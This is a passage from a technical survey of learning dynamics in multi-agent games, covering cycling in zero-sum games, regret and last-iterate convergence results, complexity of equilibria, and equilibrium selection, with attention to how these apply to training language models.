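In the run above, the two players' probabilities of heads average 0.40 and 0.44 over the first 12 rounds and 0.46 and 0.55 over the first 40. Over the first 1,000, both averages are within 0.03 of 0.5. Each round, the matcher's running total changes by 0.4 times the mismatcher's deviation from 0.5, so the mismatcher's average deviation over T rounds is the overall change in the matcher's total divided by 0.4T. Bailey and Piliouras show that each lap pushes the totals outward by a roughly constant amount and takes time proportional to their size. The totals therefore grow only about as fast as √T, and the average deviation shrinks like 1/√T.

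A more general argument uses regret. A player's average regret is how much more it would have earned per round by playing the best fixed policy throughout. Write u(x, y) for the first player's expected reward, and suppose the two players' average regrets after T rounds are at most ε₁ and ε₂. Then, for any alternative policies x′ and y′,

(1/T) Σ u(x′, y_t) − (1/T) Σ u(x_t, y_t) ≤ ε₁

(1/T) Σ u(x_t, y_t) − (1/T) Σ u(x_t, y′) ≤ ε₂.

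Expected reward is linear in each player's probabilities, so the average of u(x′, y_t) over the rounds equals u(x′, ȳ), where ȳ is the second player's average policy. Adding the two lines cancels what the players actually earned and leaves

u(x′, ȳ) − u(x̄, y′) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

When x′ and y′ are best replies, the left-hand side is the NashConv of the average policies. So if both regrets go to zero, the average policies approach equilibrium.

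Many learning rules achieve vanishing regret. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study a family of them called Follow the Regularised Leader in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*. Each player adds up what each action would have earned so far, then plays the policy that maximises this total minus a convex function h, which penalises policies that concentrate on one action. Multiplicative weights and the gradient rule with running totals both belong to this family. In continuous time, a player's average regret after time t is at most (max h − min h)/t, whatever its opponents do.

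Yet Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that these same learners can cycle forever. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use every action with positive probability, then from almost every starting point, the policies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different functions h.

The proof tracks the differences between the actions' accumulated payoffs. An action's payoff depends only on the opponent's policy, so any region of starting points keeps its volume as learning proceeds and can't shrink to a point. A second quantity, which in matching pennies is the distance from 50/50, stays constant and keeps the payoff differences bounded. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a bounded system that preserves volume keeps returning close to its starting point.

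The players gradually abandon any action that no equilibrium uses, and they can cycle among the rest. They converge if the game has only one equilibrium and neither player randomises in it.

### Why the average is little help for a language model

Developers usually deploy the last checkpoint. In the run above, stopping at update 12 would give a mismatcher that plays heads 98% of the time, and an opponent that noticed would win almost every round.

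Averaging is simple when a policy is a table of probabilities, but Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) note in *The Harder Path* that it is unclear how to average policies represented by neural networks. Averaging the networks' weights gives a different result from averaging their probabilities. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and plays heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If one checkpoint plays heads 98% of the time and another 30%, the average policy plays heads 64% of the time, but a model with the average of the two weights plays heads 82% of the time.

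A developer could instead store many checkpoints and pick one at random for each game, which reproduces the average exactly. Adapters take little storage, but the developer would have to deploy every checkpoint, including ones that are easy to beat on their own.

The regret proof also doesn't carry over directly to games with many steps. It moves an average inside u, which is valid only because u is linear. In these games, the return multiplies together probabilities from different states, so it isn't linear in a state-by-state policy. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that averaging policies may then fail altogether. These problems have led theorists to look for last-iterate convergence.

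### Optimistic updates

An optimistic learner assumes that its gradient will keep changing as it just did. Where plain gradient ascent uses the current gradient g_t, an optimistic update uses

x_{t+1} = x_t + η(2g_t − g_{t−1}).

In matching pennies, the matcher's correction, η(g_t − g_{t−1}), is proportional to how far the mismatcher just moved. When the matcher favours heads, the mismatcher moves towards tails, and it moves further when the matcher's preference is stronger. The correction therefore pulls the matcher back towards 50/50, roughly in proportion to how far the matcher is from 50/50. This pull turns the outward spiral into an inward one.

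Fiegel and colleagues report that with exact gradients, the last policies of optimistic mirror descent, a general form of this method, approach equilibrium at a geometric rate. The rate depends on a game-specific constant that can be tiny. Other researchers have since proved that without such a constant, the method can't guarantee even a 1/T last-iterate rate.

Sampled gradients weaken the case for optimistic updates. If the errors in successive gradients are independent and have equal variance, 2g_t − g_{t−1} has five times the variance of g_t. Language model training estimates its gradients from a few responses per prompt, so it might need many more samples to benefit from these updates.

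### Penalties

Another repair is to penalise each player for moving away from a reference policy, as the KL penalty does in language model training. For a hand calculation, the squared distance can stand in for the KL divergence, since the two are nearly proportional close to the reference. Let each player's reference be its starting policy, 0.70 for the matcher and 0.50 for the mismatcher, and subtract the squared distance from its reward. The gradients become

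matcher: 4(y − 0.5) − 2(x − 0.7)
mismatcher: −4(x − 0.5) − 2(y − 0.5).

The table compares three runs with the same starting point and step size (0.1). Each cell gives the matcher's probability of heads, then the mismatcher's.

| Update | Plain gradient | Optimistic | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.51, 0.23 | 0.45, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.31 |
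| 8 | 0.14, 0.46 | 0.41, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.43, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.56, 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.00, 0.63 | 0.52, 0.46 | 0.56, 0.40 |
| Long run | keeps circling | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.54, 0.42 |

Both repairs eventually cut the remaining distance by about 11% per update, but the penalised players approach the wrong point, 0.54 and 0.42. NashConv in the original game is 0.24 there, compared with 0.40 at the start.

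A weaker penalty moves the equilibrium less but requires smaller steps. At a quarter of the strength, the equilibrium is at 0.50 and 0.48, with a NashConv of 0.06, but the players spiral outward again unless the step size is reduced from 0.1 to about 0.06. A developer can also keep the strong penalty and, once training settles, make the current policies the new references. In this example, the distance from 50/50 falls from 0.20 to 0.09 after the first round of training and to 0.04 after the second.

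For larger games, theorists often reward entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. Player i receives its usual reward plus τ times its policy's entropy, where τ sets the strength of the bonus. At equilibrium, the probability of each action is then proportional to exp(its expected reward/τ). Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, gives a short proof that only one such equilibrium exists. Suppose there were two, p and q, and write v_i(p) for the list of expected rewards of player i's actions against the others' policies in p. Taking logarithms of the equilibrium condition and subtracting one equilibrium from the other gives

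τ Σ_i [KL(p_i‖q_i) + KL(q_i‖p_i)] = Σ_i ⟨p_i − q_i, v_i(p) − v_i(q)⟩.

The right-hand side contains only sums of all players' rewards, which cancel in a zero-sum game. The KL divergences must therefore all be zero, so p and q are the same. The argument also works for a KL penalty towards a reference model, because the reference drops out in the subtraction. (A later section considers penalties as a way to choose among several equilibria.)

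Cycling can occur without independent learning or noise, and a penalty can fix it there too. *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) considers a method that evaluates the current policies exactly, then solves the resulting one-step game for both players at once. The plain version can cycle, but adding a penalty and shrinking it on a fixed schedule makes the method converge, with an error that falls geometrically.

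The KL term in language model training is already a suitable penalty, but with the coefficients of 0 or 0.001 mentioned earlier, it would do little or nothing to damp the cycling in a zero-sum run.

### Letting one player learn faster

If one player adapts much faster than the other, the slow player effectively faces an opponent that has already found its best reply. The slow player then has an ordinary optimisation problem, which is to maximise its own payoff against a worst-case opponent.

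In matching pennies, suppose the mismatcher switches at once to its best reply while the matcher takes tiny steps. When the matcher favours heads, the mismatcher plays tails, and the matcher moves towards 50/50. Once the matcher crosses that point, the mismatcher switches to heads. The matcher ends up within one small step of equilibrium, while the mismatcher keeps switching between always playing heads and always playing tails.

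Daskalakis and colleagues prove a version of this for zero-sum Markov games. Both players run policy gradient with some random exploration, and each sees only the state and its own actions and rewards. The slow player's worst-case result, averaged over training, comes within ε of the best achievable after a number of games polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game. For this guarantee, the slow player's step size scales as ε^10.5 and the fast player's as ε^6. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the slow player's steps are about 30,000 times smaller than the fast player's.

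The guarantee covers only the slow player, and it applies to a randomly chosen checkpoint rather than the last one. The players must also agree in advance which will be slow. These limits matter less to a developer who trains an attacker only to strengthen a defender, since they can make the defender the slow player and discard the attacker.

### How fast the last policies converge

Since 2023, theorists have proved last-iterate convergence rates for players that learn without coordinating. They usually assume bandit feedback, in which each player sees the reward for the action it took but not what its other actions would have earned. The players also don't see each other's actions.

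In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) proved the first such rate for one-step games. Each player runs a form of multiplicative weights with an entropy bonus that shrinks over time, so the equilibrium of the game with the bonus gradually approaches that of the original game. The paper also extends the method to Markov games in which play keeps returning to every state. An earlier method for these games, based on optimistic gradients, required coordinated updates and some advance knowledge of the game.

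Two later papers improved these rates. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) replaced entropy with a penalty that rises steeply as any action's probability approaches zero. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) achieved the same rate in Markov games.

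The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The gap is the NashConv of the current policies, except in Ma's result, where it is the largest gain available to any one player.

| Result | Type of game | What each player observes | Gap after t rounds or updates | Increase in t needed to halve the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cai and colleagues | One step | Own reward | t^(−1/8) | 256 times |
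| Fiegel and colleagues | One step | Own reward | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Cai and colleagues | Markov game with recurring states | Own reward, state | about t^(−1/9) | 512 times |
| Zhang | Markov game with recurring states | Own reward, state | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| Ma | Network of players, fixed number of steps | Full rules of the game, everyone's policies | 1/t | 2 times |

When players can't see each other's actions, t^(−1/4) is the best possible rate at which their current policies can converge to equilibrium. Fiegel and colleagues proved this limit in 2025, using games in which one player's equilibrium policy makes all of the other's actions equally good. As that player approaches equilibrium, the other learns less and less from its rewards about which action to prefer. Average policies can converge faster, at t^(−1/2), because the players can keep playing informative but exploitable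 policies.

Markov games are harder because the value of an action depends on future play, which is also changing. Zhang's method holds its estimates of future rewards fixed until play has visited every state at least once, then adjusts them by a limited amount. This gives the policies time to adapt before the estimates change again.

Even so, the guaranteed convergence is slow. With one state, two actions per player and no future rewards, Zhang's bound ensures a gap of 0.1 only after about 2.6 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

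For Markov games in which some states may never recur, Cai and colleagues prove only a weaker property. They bound the average gap at the states the players visit, computed as if both would play optimally from the next step on, and this bound shrinks as t^(−1/10).

Ma's September 2026 result covers more than two players. Each player's reward is the sum of pairwise interactions with its neighbours in a network, and all players' rewards add up to zero. The method combines optimism with an entropy bonus. With N players, H steps and A actions per player, it takes about N²H³·log(A)/ε updates to reduce the gap to ε.

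This much faster rate depends on players having much more information. Every player knows the rules of the game and sees everyone's current policy. Ma's experiments used three players, five steps, two states and two actions. The result also requires a fixed number of steps, because in games without a time limit, finding an equilibrium with policies that don't change over time is computationally intractable in general.

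### Which assumptions large neural policies break

The last-iterate rates for Markov games under bandit feedback assume that play returns to every state, whatever the players do. Conversations don't satisfy this assumption, because once two conversations diverge, they rarely reach the same text again. Zhang's method would never finish visiting every state, so it would never update its estimates of future rewards. The t^(−1/10) bound from Cai and colleagues doesn't need the assumption, but it doesn't show that the policies themselves converge.

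The number of actions is another obstacle, since an action may be an entire response. Zhang's bound grows in proportion to this number. Ma's bound depends only on its logarithm, which is manageable even for long responses, but Ma's method computes an update for every action in every state.

The t^(−1/4) limit assumes that players can't see each other's actions. It doesn't necessarily apply to language models, because agents in a conversation read each other's messages and the trainer records everything. Fiegel and colleagues note that players who see each other's moves could estimate the whole payoff table and reach t^(−1/2). For language models, however, that table would be very large, with a row for every possible response.

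As in potential games, the most basic problem is that the proofs assume tabular policies, whereas a neural network's rewards depend on its weights in a highly nonlinear way. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that cycling persists in a large class of games with this kind of nonlinearity. Training can also stop at spurious equilibria, where the gradients are zero but the policies are not an equilibrium of the underlying game.

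The matching pennies players can get stuck in this way if each controls its probability through a single weight, as in the averaging example. The gradient with respect to the weight is the original gradient multiplied by x(1 − x), which is about 0.001 at a probability of 0.999. A player that has spiralled out to the edge therefore almost stops learning, even while it loses nearly every round.

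## What can be guaranteed when interests are mixed?

Independent learners have no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium in general-sum games, except in potential games. In other general-sum games, theorists have proved that whole families of learning rules must sometimes fail to reach one, and that the rules that do succeed can take exponentially long. The remaining guarantees are weaker. Learners that start near a sufficiently stable equilibrium usually converge to it, and the play of many learners, taken over the whole of training, approaches a set of outcomes that is larger than the set of Nash equilibria and includes some that no designer would accept.

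### Learners that don't know each other's rewards

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) calls a learning rule uncoupled if a player's update can depend on everyone's current policies and its own rewards, but not on the other players' rewards. Independent reinforcement learning fits this description. The paper proves that no uncoupled rule guarantees convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game that has only one.

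One of their proofs uses a game with three players, each with two actions. Player 1 wants to mismatch player 2, player 2 wants to mismatch player 3, and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. When every mismatch earns a reward of 1, the only equilibrium is for all three to play 50/50. If one of player 3's rewards changes slightly, player 1 must adjust its probabilities to keep player 3 indifferent between its two actions. In the new equilibrium, player 1 plays its first action with some probability y close to 0.5, and the other two still play 50/50.

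A convergent rule has to leave player 1 at rest at this new equilibrium. But player 1's own rewards haven't changed and it can't see player 3's, so it must also stay at rest at the same point in the original game. This is true for every y near 0.5. In the original game, then, nothing pulls player 1 back when it alone drifts away from 50/50. If F_i is the speed at which player i's probability x_i changes, then at the equilibrium

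∂F_1/∂x_1 = ∂F_2/∂x_2 = ∂F_3/∂x_3 = 0.

These three numbers are the diagonal entries of the matrix that governs motion near the equilibrium, so their sum equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. The equilibrium can attract nearby policies in the way the theorem requires only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which means the sum can't be zero.

The proof covers smooth rules in continuous time that respond only to the current policies. It doesn't cover two-player zero-sum games or potential games, where a player's own rewards reveal enough about everyone else's. Randomness and memory can also make convergence possible. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can, with probability one, find an equilibrium in which no player randomises, whenever one exists.

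Such methods search for an equilibrium, and the search can be slow. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that in games with n players and two actions each, any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds exponential in n to guarantee even an approximate equilibrium. With two players, the number of rounds grows as a power of the number of actions, which is still very large when each action is a whole response from a language model, because there are so many possible responses.

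Anticipating the other players' moves, as the optimistic updates in the previous section do, helps in some games but not all. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes two four-player games that have the same payoff matrices and the same mixed equilibrium but differ in which players affect which. An anticipatory rule that can reach the equilibrium in the first game can't reach it in the second.

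### Learners that know everything

Sharing the reward functions would not remove every obstacle. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) studies the following two-player game, with the row player's reward listed first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row 2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

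The game's equilibria form a closed loop of six line segments, which passes through the outcome worth 1 to each player and the outcome worth 0 to each. The space of all joint policies is solid, with no holes. If play from every starting point flowed to the loop and could stay nowhere else, the motion would gradually shrink this solid space onto the loop without tearing it. That is impossible, for the same reason that a disc can't be shrunk onto its rim without tearing.

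The theorem applies to any continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule, however much the players know. Under every such rule, either some starting points in this game lead to cycling or to a resting place that isn't an equilibrium, or the players abandon some equilibrium they had already reached. The last possibility has to be included because a rule can move the players from every starting point to one equilibrium chosen in advance. Such a rule always reaches a Nash equilibrium, but it makes the players leave any other equilibrium they start at.

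A continuous loop of equilibria is unusual, and small changes to the rewards break it up into isolated points. For games with isolated equilibria, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that works. It picks one equilibrium and moves the players straight towards it, at a speed proportional to the total they could gain by deviating (the NashConv of their current policies), so they stop at any equilibrium on the way. But using this rule requires computing the chosen equilibrium first. If the aim is only an approximate equilibrium, the impossibility also holds for a whole range of games around this one, for tolerances up to about 0.09 when rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

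### Why equilibria are hard to compute

Finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to a class of problems called PPAD. Every problem in the class has a solution, but the proof of this gives no quick way to find one. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) study a standard example, the generalised circuit, in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*. A generalised circuit is a set of variables between 0 and 1 joined by gates. One gate might require a variable to equal the sum of two others, and another might require it to be near 1 if one variable is smaller than another. The gates can form loops, so the values can't simply be computed one after another. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment of values satisfies all the gates.

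If every gate may be off by 1/2, setting all the variables to 1/2 is a solution. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos proved that for any constant error of 1/6 or more, an algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. They also proved that for smaller constant errors, the problem is as hard as any in PPAD.

A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class PPAD. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and few researchers expect to, though nobody has proved that none exists. Hardness also limits learning, because if a learning rule quickly reached equilibrium in every game, one could quickly solve any PPAD problem by translating it into a game and simulating the learners. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) makes the stronger conjecture that if every game had a convergent rule whose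 individual steps were easy to compute, then all PPAD problems would be easy. Hardness describes the worst case, so particular games may still be easy.

In one-step games, linear programming finds coarse correlated equilibria quickly. In Markov games, the natural counterpart is a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, which prescribes the same distribution over joint actions whenever play returns to the same state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-hard. This holds even when there are only two players, they take turns, and neither the discount factor nor the permitted error is extreme.

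Their proof relies on players taking turns. If only one player's action matters in each state, there is nothing to correlate, so a coarse correlated equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium. That left open whether the hardness came from the turn-taking. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, considered games in which both players affect the rewards but only one ever affects the next state. The players' actions can be correlated in these games, and the problem is still PPAD-hard with two actions per player.

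Both results hold unconditionally at constant accuracy if the equilibrium must hold from every state. If it only has to hold on average over starting states, they depend on the conjecture that generalised circuits stay hard to solve even when a small share of the gates may fail completely.

The obstacle disappears if policies may also depend on the step number. One can then work backwards from the last step, solving an easy one-step problem in each state. Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns such policies without knowing the game in advance, provided the players share a source of random numbers. A conversation with a fixed number of turns belongs to this easier class because the text so far shows which turn it is. However, the computation required still grows with the number of states, and the number of possible conversations is enormous.

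### What coarse correlated equilibria permit

In a one-step game, if every player's average regret goes to zero, the distribution of their joint play over time approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This is the most general positive result about learning in games, and it holds for any rewards. However, *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) shows that the set can include even play made up entirely of strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

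For example, suppose two agents exchange data. Each chooses format A or format B, and each can pad its message with useless text. An agent earns 10 if the formats match and 0 if they don't. It loses 2 if it pads, whatever the other agent does, so both padded actions are strictly dominated. A referee flips a coin and tells both agents to send padded A on heads and padded B on tails.

| One agent's policy, while the other follows the referee | Average reward |
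| --- | --- |
| Follow the referee | 8 |
| Always send A without padding | 5 |
| Always send A with padding | 3 |

By symmetry, the figures for B are the same. No fixed action beats following the referee, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which both agents pad every message. It would remain one even if the designer raised the penalty for padding from 2 to 5. An agent compares the referee's advice only with actions it could commit to before the coin lands, and committing to one action loses the benefit of matching formats.

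An agent that could revise its action after hearing the advice would drop the padding. A correlated equilibrium also requires that no agent gain from such a revision, so it excludes dominated actions. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, though not Nash equilibria. Particular learning rules may also do better than the general guarantee. For instance, the padding game is a potential game, and small gradient steps would steadily reduce the padding, which low regret alone doesn't guarantee.

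### Convergence near a stable equilibrium

Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, ask which equilibria attract policy gradient learners that are already nearby. They call an equilibrium π* stable if, for every other joint policy π close to it,

Σ_i ⟨∇_{π_i} V_i(π), π_i − π*_i⟩ < 0.

The inequality holds when the players' gradients, taken together, point back towards π*. In matching pennies the sum is zero, which is why the players circle the equilibrium. In the sharing game from the first section, both "grab, share" equilibria satisfy the inequality, but the coin-flipping equilibrium does not, because the gradients push the players away from it in some directions.

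If learners start close enough to a stable equilibrium and use suitable step sizes, the probability that they converge to it can be made as close to 1 as desired. They may fail to converge if noisy gradient estimates push them too far away early on. Under a somewhat stronger condition, the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks as 1/√n after n episodes, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many episodes. These results apply to the learners' current policies, not to the average of their policies over time.

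The strongest result is for strict equilibria, in which nobody randomises and any deviation lowers the deviator's own payoff. With a small change to how the method keeps probabilities valid, the learners reach such an equilibrium exactly, after finitely many updates. A language model can't reach one exactly, because its output probabilities never become zero. The proofs also again assume that policies are stored as a table of probabilities.

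An equilibrium can be strict whether or not the designer wants it. Mutual defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is strict, and so is "grab, share". Local convergence therefore stabilizes bad equilibria as well as good ones, which is relevant to the defection in trained language models described in a later section.

### Regret when actions change the future

The link between low regret and coarse correlated equilibrium doesn't carry over directly to Markov games. In a one-step game, a player can use the others' past actions to calculate what any fixed alternative would have earned. In a Markov game, a different policy would have led to different states, so all the players would have learned from different data and later adopted different policies. A player can't work out those policies from the record of play, and so can't calculate what the alternative would have earned.

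D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem with a more modest comparison. Each time play visits a state, they ask what a player would have gained by changing only its current action, if everyone then followed the policies they held at that moment. Let Q_i(s, a; Π) be player i's expected return when the players take joint action a in state s and follow the joint policy Π afterwards. The gain from switching to action b is

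G_i(s, b; Π) = (average of Q_i(s, (b, a_−i); Π) over the others' actions) − V_i(s; Π).

For each player and state, one adds up these gains over all the visits and picks the single action b with the largest total. The gap after T steps is

gap_T = (1/T) Σ_i Σ_s max(0, max_b Σ_{visits t to s} G_i(s, b; Π_t)).

D'Andrea and Light call this quantity adaptive Markov coarse regret. If it goes to zero, no fixed action in any commonly visited state would have brought a lasting improvement, judged by the policies in use at the time.

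They then show how to make it small. Suppose each learner keeps estimates of Q and V and runs an ordinary no-regret rule separately in every state, treating the estimates as rewards. With N players,

|gap_T − (total regret over all states)/T| ≤ 2N × (average error of the estimates).

A learner therefore needs low regret in each state and accurate estimates of the current joint policy's expected return. Single-agent reinforcement learning has standard methods for estimating returns, but here the estimates have to track policies that may never stop changing.

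When the gap vanishes, training approaches what D'Andrea and Light call a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium. It is a lottery over complete joint policies. Imagine that a referee secretly draws one joint policy Π, and that play under Π then arrives at some state s. The players see s but not Π. Before hearing the action Π prescribes, a player may commit to an action b for this one step, after which everyone follows Π. The lottery is an equilibrium if, for every player, action and state that can occur,

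average of G_i(s, b; Π), given that play is in s, ≤ 0.

In a game with only one state, this is an ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium. If the lottery always draws the same joint policy and that policy visits every state, the policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium from every state.

The lottery differs from the stationary coarse correlated equilibrium that is hard to compute. Averaging the lottery's policies state by state would give a single distribution over joint actions in each state. This averaging changes nothing in a one-step game, but in a Markov game it changes what happens later and therefore what a deviation is worth now. Farina and colleagues find a similar divide. In their games, no-regret learning quickly produces a lottery over policies drawn from a shared random seed, and the problem is hard only when each state must have one fixed rule.

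### Two algorithms and a converse

D'Andrea and Light prove that the gap shrinks to zero under two fairly standard algorithms. The actor-critic version learns from a single unbroken run of play. Each player sees the others' actions, but not their policies or rewards. The critic updates estimates of Q and V, and the actor runs a no-regret rule, such as multiplicative weights, in each state. The actor's step size shrinks faster than the critic's, so the critic can track the changing policies. The players also explore at random, but less often over time, and random play must be able to reach any state from any other.

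The gap shrinks on average as T^(−r), for any r below 1/(2N(d + 1) + 4), where d is the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. With two players and two states, r must be below 1/12, so halving the gap takes more than 4,000 times as many steps.

The other algorithm is a policy gradient method, closer to how developers train language models. Each player updates only between episodes, using the total of its own rewards. Leonardos and colleagues analysed a very similar method in Markov potential games, where it approaches a Nash equilibrium. In a general game it guarantees only the lottery. After E episodes, the average gap is at most a constant times

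N·A^(3/2)·√S·E^(−1/3)/(1 − γ),

where A is the largest number of actions and S the number of states. Halving the gap takes eight times as many episodes.

No proof that relies only on low regret and accurate estimates can rule out any equilibrium lottery. In a converse theorem, D'Andrea and Light show that for each such lottery, there are learners with both properties whose play converges to it. Their construction is artificial, since the learners agree on the target beforehand, and a particular algorithm may reach only some of the lotteries.

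If each player has little influence over the next state, the averaged distribution is close to a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium. For example, the error shrinks as 1/N in a routing game with N drivers. When two models converse, each has a large influence over the next state, so the approximation may be poor.

### An investment game

D'Andrea and Light illustrate the new equilibrium with a two-player game that has two states, poor and good. In either state, investing lowers a player's payoff by 1/2. The good state gives each player a payoff of 1 per step and lasts into the next step with probability 3/4, whatever the players do. The probability of moving from the poor state to the good one is zero if neither player invests, 1/3 if one does and 2/3 if both do. The discount factor is 4/5.

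Investing in the good state is pure waste, so nobody does it. In the poor state, if the players invest with probabilities x and y, the first player's gain from investing instead of not investing is

(1 − 2y)/(6 + 4x + 4y).

Each player prefers to invest exactly when the other invests with probability below 1/2. This gives three Markov perfect equilibria: either player invests alone, or both invest with probability 1/2. Stationary coarse correlated equilibria allow only the same three pairs of investment probabilities, while the lottery version allows a region of pairs.

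The table shows both players' combined discounted return starting from the poor state, calculated from these rules. The chances stated for the lotteries apply when play is in the poor state.

| Behaviour in the poor state | Average probability of investing | Combined return | Markov perfect equilibrium | Equilibrium lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always invest | 1 and 1 | 3.57 | No | No |
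| One invests, the other never does | 1 and 0 | 2.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Each invests half the time | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Lottery: both invest (7/17), only the first (5/17), only the second (5/17) | 12/17 and 12/17 | 2.94 | No | Yes |
| Lottery: one invests with probability 2/3 and the other never does, with a fair coin deciding which | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1.92 | No | Yes |

Every equilibrium in the table falls short for a designer who wanted both players to invest, but some fall much further short than others. The last lottery is worse than any Markov perfect equilibrium. Neither of its two joint policies is an equilibrium by itself, since a player whose partner never invests should always invest. The lottery is still an equilibrium because a player sees only that the state is poor, not which joint policy is in force, and committing to invest gains as much under one policy as it loses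 under the other.

### From the training run to the final policies

The guarantee a designer gets covers the long-run distribution of states and policies over training, not the final policies, which are one draw from that distribution. In the last row of the table, the last checkpoint would be a pair of policies in which one player never invests and the other invests too little.

When two fixed models sample their outputs separately, no shared signal correlates their actions. In a one-step game, any coarse correlated equilibrium they play is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, so a final pair that isn't at a Nash equilibrium doesn't meet the weaker condition either.

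A developer who controls both models could deploy the distribution itself by drawing saved checkpoints at random, as in zero-sum games, but would have to take both models from the same point in training. In the padding game, suppose the agents used padded A at half of the checkpoints and padded B at the other half. Matched checkpoints would earn each agent 8, but independently drawn ones would clash half the time and earn 3. Separate companies would find it hard to coordinate their draws. D'Andrea and Light show that a linear program can find the weights that leave the least incentive to deviate, given a list of checkpoints and estimates of the returns and state frequencies under each one.

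If the policies settle, and play keeps visiting every state a fixed share of the time, a vanishing gap means the limit is a Markov perfect equilibrium. D'Andrea and Light leave open when standard algorithms settle and how the results extend from tables to neural networks. Regret in a state becomes small only over many visits, but long conversations rarely repeat, so the models would have to carry over what they learned from similar conversations. These proofs don't show that they do. A developer who wants to know whether the final policies are an equilibrium still has to search for profitable deviations.

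## When there are several equilibria, which one does training reach?

The starting policies usually determine which equilibrium training reaches, even when another would give every agent a higher reward. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which a learning rule leads to it. An equilibrium with high rewards can have a small basin if an agent that aims for it gets a low reward when its partner does something else. Language models don't start from random play, so pretraining may place them in a particular basin before the first update. The evidence that this determines which equilibrium they reach is still indirect.

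### A stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag, which takes both of them to catch, and hare, which one can catch alone. A's reward comes first.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Hunting stag therefore earns more on average only if p is above 2/3.

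If both agents start with the same probability p of choosing stag and follow the gradient, 3p − 2, with a step size of 0.1, p falls from 0.5 to 0 in six updates. If pretraining has left both agents at p = 0.8, p rises to 1 in four updates. When the agents start at different probabilities, small gradient steps lead both to stag if the two probabilities add up to more than 4/3, as they do for agents starting at 0.9 and 0.5. Only 2/9 of all possible starting pairs lead to stag.

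Joint stag is payoff-dominant, which means that it pays every player more than joint hare does. Joint hare is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game with two actions means that a player loses more by deviating from it alone. Here that player loses 2, compared with 1 for deviating from joint stag. (If the players' losses differ, the equilibrium with the larger product of losses is risk-dominant.) The risk-dominant action is also the best reply to a partner that flips a fair coin, which is why uniform play leads to hare. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which has language models play a stag hunt with corrupted messages, credits the distinction between payoff dominance and risk dominance to Harsanyi and Selten (1988).

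The stag hunt is also a potential game. Its potential, the function that small steps increase, is 1 when both players hunt stag, 2 when both hunt hare and 0 when they differ. The potential is therefore highest when both hunt hare, even though that outcome has a lower payoff than both hunting stag.

A designer can change which equilibrium the agents reach without changing the payoffs at either equilibrium. If a lone hare hunter earned 1 instead of 3, the threshold for stag would fall from 2/3 to 2/5, and agents that started with uniform play would converge to stag.

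### The climbing game

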